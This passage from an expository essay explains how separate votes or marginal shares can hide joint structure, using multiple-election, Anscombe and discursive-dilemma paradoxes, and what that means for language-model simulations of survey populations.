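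Targeting people by two traits also requires the joint distribution, while the cost of a policy may depend on the joint distribution or only on the marginals. In Wu and Xiao's debt example, a grant of $100 for each kind of debt would cost an average of $92.70 per person, because the two shares add up to 92.7% however the debts overlap. Based on the marginals alone, a grant of $100 only for people with both kinds could cost between $0 and $40.60 per person. Based on the linked answers, it would cost $28. The pricing exercise also needs the joint distribution, because demand multiplies how often people buy by whether they can afford the price.

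### Three voters and three proposals

Three people vote on three proposals. One votes yes-yes-no, another yes-no-yes and the third no-yes-yes. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the result is yes-yes-yes, a combination nobody voted for. In a second electorate, two people vote yes-yes-yes and one votes no-no-no. Each proposal again passes by two votes to one, but two thirds of the voters chose that combination.

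Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, study results like the first one, where the winning combination gets the fewest votes of any, or ties for the fewest. The Fréchet bounds explain when nobody at all can have chosen it. If the majorities on m proposals are a₁ to aₘ, the share of people who voted for every winning side is at least

a₁ + … + aₘ − (m − 1)

If everyone votes on two proposals and each result has a majority above 50%, the majorities must overlap, so at least one voter chose the winning side on both. With three proposals, such a voter is guaranteed only if the average majority is above two thirds. With 28, the average must be above 96%.

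California had 28 statewide propositions on its ballot in November 1990. Brams and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that none matched the county's result on all 28, which is less surprising given that there are 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The result on just three of the propositions, all environmental bond issues, is more telling. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination of yes-no-yes, while about 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three.

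The US House of Representatives produced a milder case in 1993, when it passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% voted only for the trade agreement and 32% only for the budget.

Voting on each issue separately chooses the best package by one standard. A package gains a point each time it agrees with a voter on an issue and loses a point each time it disagrees. Brams and colleagues prove that the winner of the separate votes has the highest total, and they compare the score to a Borda count. Each vote adds to the total separately, so the total depends only on the marginals and is the same for the two electorates of three. In both, yes-yes-yes agrees with the voters in six of nine cases. But in one electorate every voter gets their way on two of the three issues, while in the other, two voters get their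 way on all three and one on none.

Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976, is that a majority of voters can be on the losing side of a majority of issues. Suppose five people vote yes-no-no, no-yes-no, no-no-yes, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes on three proposals. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters lose on two of the three proposals. If three people had voted for everything and two against everything, the totals would be the same, but a majority of voters would have won every time.

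The paradox cannot happen when the winning sides average at least 75% of the vote. If more than half the voters disagreed with the result on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all individual votes would be on the losing side. An analyst can calculate this average from the marginals.

### Groups that must reach a consistent conclusion

Some questions are logically connected, and then separate majorities can contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it:

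| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The share of judges who find the defendant liable is the share who accept both premises. When two thirds accept each premise, anywhere from one third to two thirds can accept both, so the marginals don't determine the verdict.

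List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, treat all people alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only people's judgments on that proposition. No such rule always produces complete and consistent collective judgments when the propositions are connected as they are here. Because the rule treats people alike, it can decide each proposition only from the number of people who accept it, which is a marginal. The theorem therefore covers every procedure that applies the same fixed standard to each marginal, whether that standard is a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity.

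One way out is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. Another works if the joint distribution allows people to be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. List and Pettit mention that deliberation might bring a group closer to such an ordering, though they note that its effect is disputed.

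These results matter when language models simulate a deliberating group. Suppose that two thirds of a large assembly accept each of two premises, that the odds ratio between the premises is 6, and that members vote for the conclusion only if they accept both. Then 53% accept both, and the conclusion passes. A simulated assembly with the right marginals but independent answers would have only 44% accepting both, so it would reject the conclusion. If the members vote on each premise instead, both assemblies reach the same result. The data a simulation needs therefore depend on the group's voting procedure as well as its members' views. The joint distribution describes only members' initial views, so a simulation of deliberation must also correctly model how they respond to one another's arguments.

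### Does separability rescue issue-by-issue decisions?

A defender of separate votes can reply that a package may be acceptable even if nobody chose it. In the electorate of yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, all three issues pass and each person gets two wishes out of three, which looks like a fair compromise. The reply is strongest when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the others. In that case, according to Lang and Xia (2016) in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, people can vote for what they want on each issue without regretting it later, and separate majority votes will select the package that would beat every other head to head, if there is one.

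Separability does not guarantee a good outcome, though. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, point out that these same three voters could all prefer no-no-no to yes-yes-yes. Suppose each voter gains 1 from every proposal they support that passes and loses 3 from every one they oppose that passes. These preferences are separable, and the gains and losses simply add up:

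| Electorate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-yes, no-no-no | +3 | +3 | −9 | −3 |

In the first electorate, everyone would be better off if all three proposals failed. No package beats every other one there, so the head-to-head guarantee doesn't apply. In the second electorate, two of the three people benefit.

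The total is −3 in both rows because it is a sum of gains and losses on single issues. If we knew the marginal distribution of gains and losses on each issue, we could calculate average welfare without linked data. Vote shares, like pairwise shares, don't contain that information. Even if we knew those distributions, we would need the joint distribution to know whether the package harms everyone or only one person.

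Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove that the difficulty is general. With three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, any rule that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately in the same way can select a package that everyone likes less than some alternative. This can happen because such rules sometimes select a package that nobody voted for. Every voter then disagrees with it on at least one proposal, and if that is the proposal each cares about most, they may all prefer the exact opposite package. Majority voting avoids this problem when there are two proposals and an odd number of voters, or when everyone gives all proposals equal weight, because the outcome in the latter case has the smallest possible total number of disagreements with voters.

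Without separability, the results can be much worse. In an example from Lang and Xia, a town decides whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Of its 101 voters, 50 want only the pool, 50 want only the court, and one wants both. The 100 who want only one facility would rather have neither than both, perhaps because of the cost. If everyone votes for the facilities in their favourite combination, each facility passes by 51 votes to 50, and the town builds both, the outcome that 100 of the 101 voters like least. The vote totals would be the same if 51 people wanted both and 50 wanted neither.

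Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that, with such preferences, majority rule can choose a package that loses to every other package, or even one that every voter ranks last. In *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, Saari and Sieberg (2001) trace these problems to information lost when voters decide issues separately. They work out every way people could have voted that fits the separate totals. This set resembles the Fréchet class, which contains every joint distribution with given marginals.

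Lang and Xia note that only a very small proportion of the possible rankings of packages are separable. This is weak evidence about voters, because it treats all rankings as equally plausible, which they may not be. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) give a better reason to doubt that preferences are separable. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, they model voters who care about the total cost of what passes, and find that these voters' preferences are non-separable in all but the most extreme cases. In *How Does Separability Affect The Desirability Of Referendum Election Outcomes?*, Hodge and Schwallier (2006) found highly undesirable outcomes in randomly generated elections, so such outcomes aren't limited to contrived examples.

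Linked ballots would help but would not settle which package to choose. In the town's case, they would show that only one person chose both facilities, but not whether the other 100 rank that package second or last. To learn that, the town has to ask about packages. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve or rank whole packages, which is practical for at most about eight packages. Lacy and Niou also consider voting on one issue after another and trading votes, both of which prevent a package that everyone ranks last from being chosen. They add that these methods suit legislatures better than referendums.

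A developer who wants a language model to help choose a policy package faces the same limits. Matching the support for each policy is not enough, and neither is matching complete sets of answers about single policies, unless the developer can safely assume that preferences are separable and about equally strong. Otherwise, simulated respondents would have to judge whole packages, and the developer would have to check those judgments against people's.

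### Reporting shares and sampling views

Reporting how many people support each policy requires only the marginals, but these are still hard to get right. When Wu and Xiao asked Jev for six population shares, the errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. The largest error was on whether men and women are similar as parents, where the survey share was 33.5% and Jev's was 57.0%.

Accurate shares can mislead readers who combine them into an average person. Ellenberg (2018) discusses US budget polls in which most people want to cut spending but oppose cutting each particular programme. Such results make the average voter look inconsistent, even if every actual voter has a coherent plan. Suppose a third of voters want higher taxes and no cuts, a third want to cut only defence, and a third want to cut only Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Then two thirds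 favour cuts, two thirds oppose cutting defence and two thirds oppose cutting Medicare.

A chat model trained to sample views needs only the marginals if each user asks one question. If 60% of people say yes to A, the model can reflect the population by answering yes in 60% of conversations, and no user sees a combination of answers. The model needs the joint distribution once a conversation covers several issues, or one response sets out a whole political position. Suppose half of people say yes to both of two questions and half say no to both. A model that samples each answer separately will say yes to one and no to the other in half of the conversations that cover both, though nobody in the population holds that combination of views.

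There is a good case for training a model to match marginals when it will be used for only a single question, because modeling the dependence between answers to different questions better would not change what the user sees.

Williams and colleagues call marginal measures essential but describe matching them as "a low bar for success". They argue that representing a population also requires matching the correlations between answers. They draw on social science, where theories of culture such as Schwartz's theory of basic human values rest on patterns across many answers. If a simulated population gave each answer at the right rate but had the wrong correlations, a researcher could find different cultural dimensions in it from those found among people.

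These positions conflict only if "representative" has to mean the same thing for every use. Marginals can support the claim that a model reproduces the answers to single questions. A developer who publishes simulated respondents as a dataset is claiming more, because others will cross-tabulate the answers, run regressions and look for clusters.

Wu and Xiao recommend checking the combinations of answers that a simulation actually uses, with a tolerance chosen for the application. Suppose a lender needs the share of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan to within five percentage points. Jev's original estimate would not be accurate enough. Raking it to the survey's marginals leaves an error of 3.7 points, which would be small enough for this lender but not for one that needs the figure to within two points.
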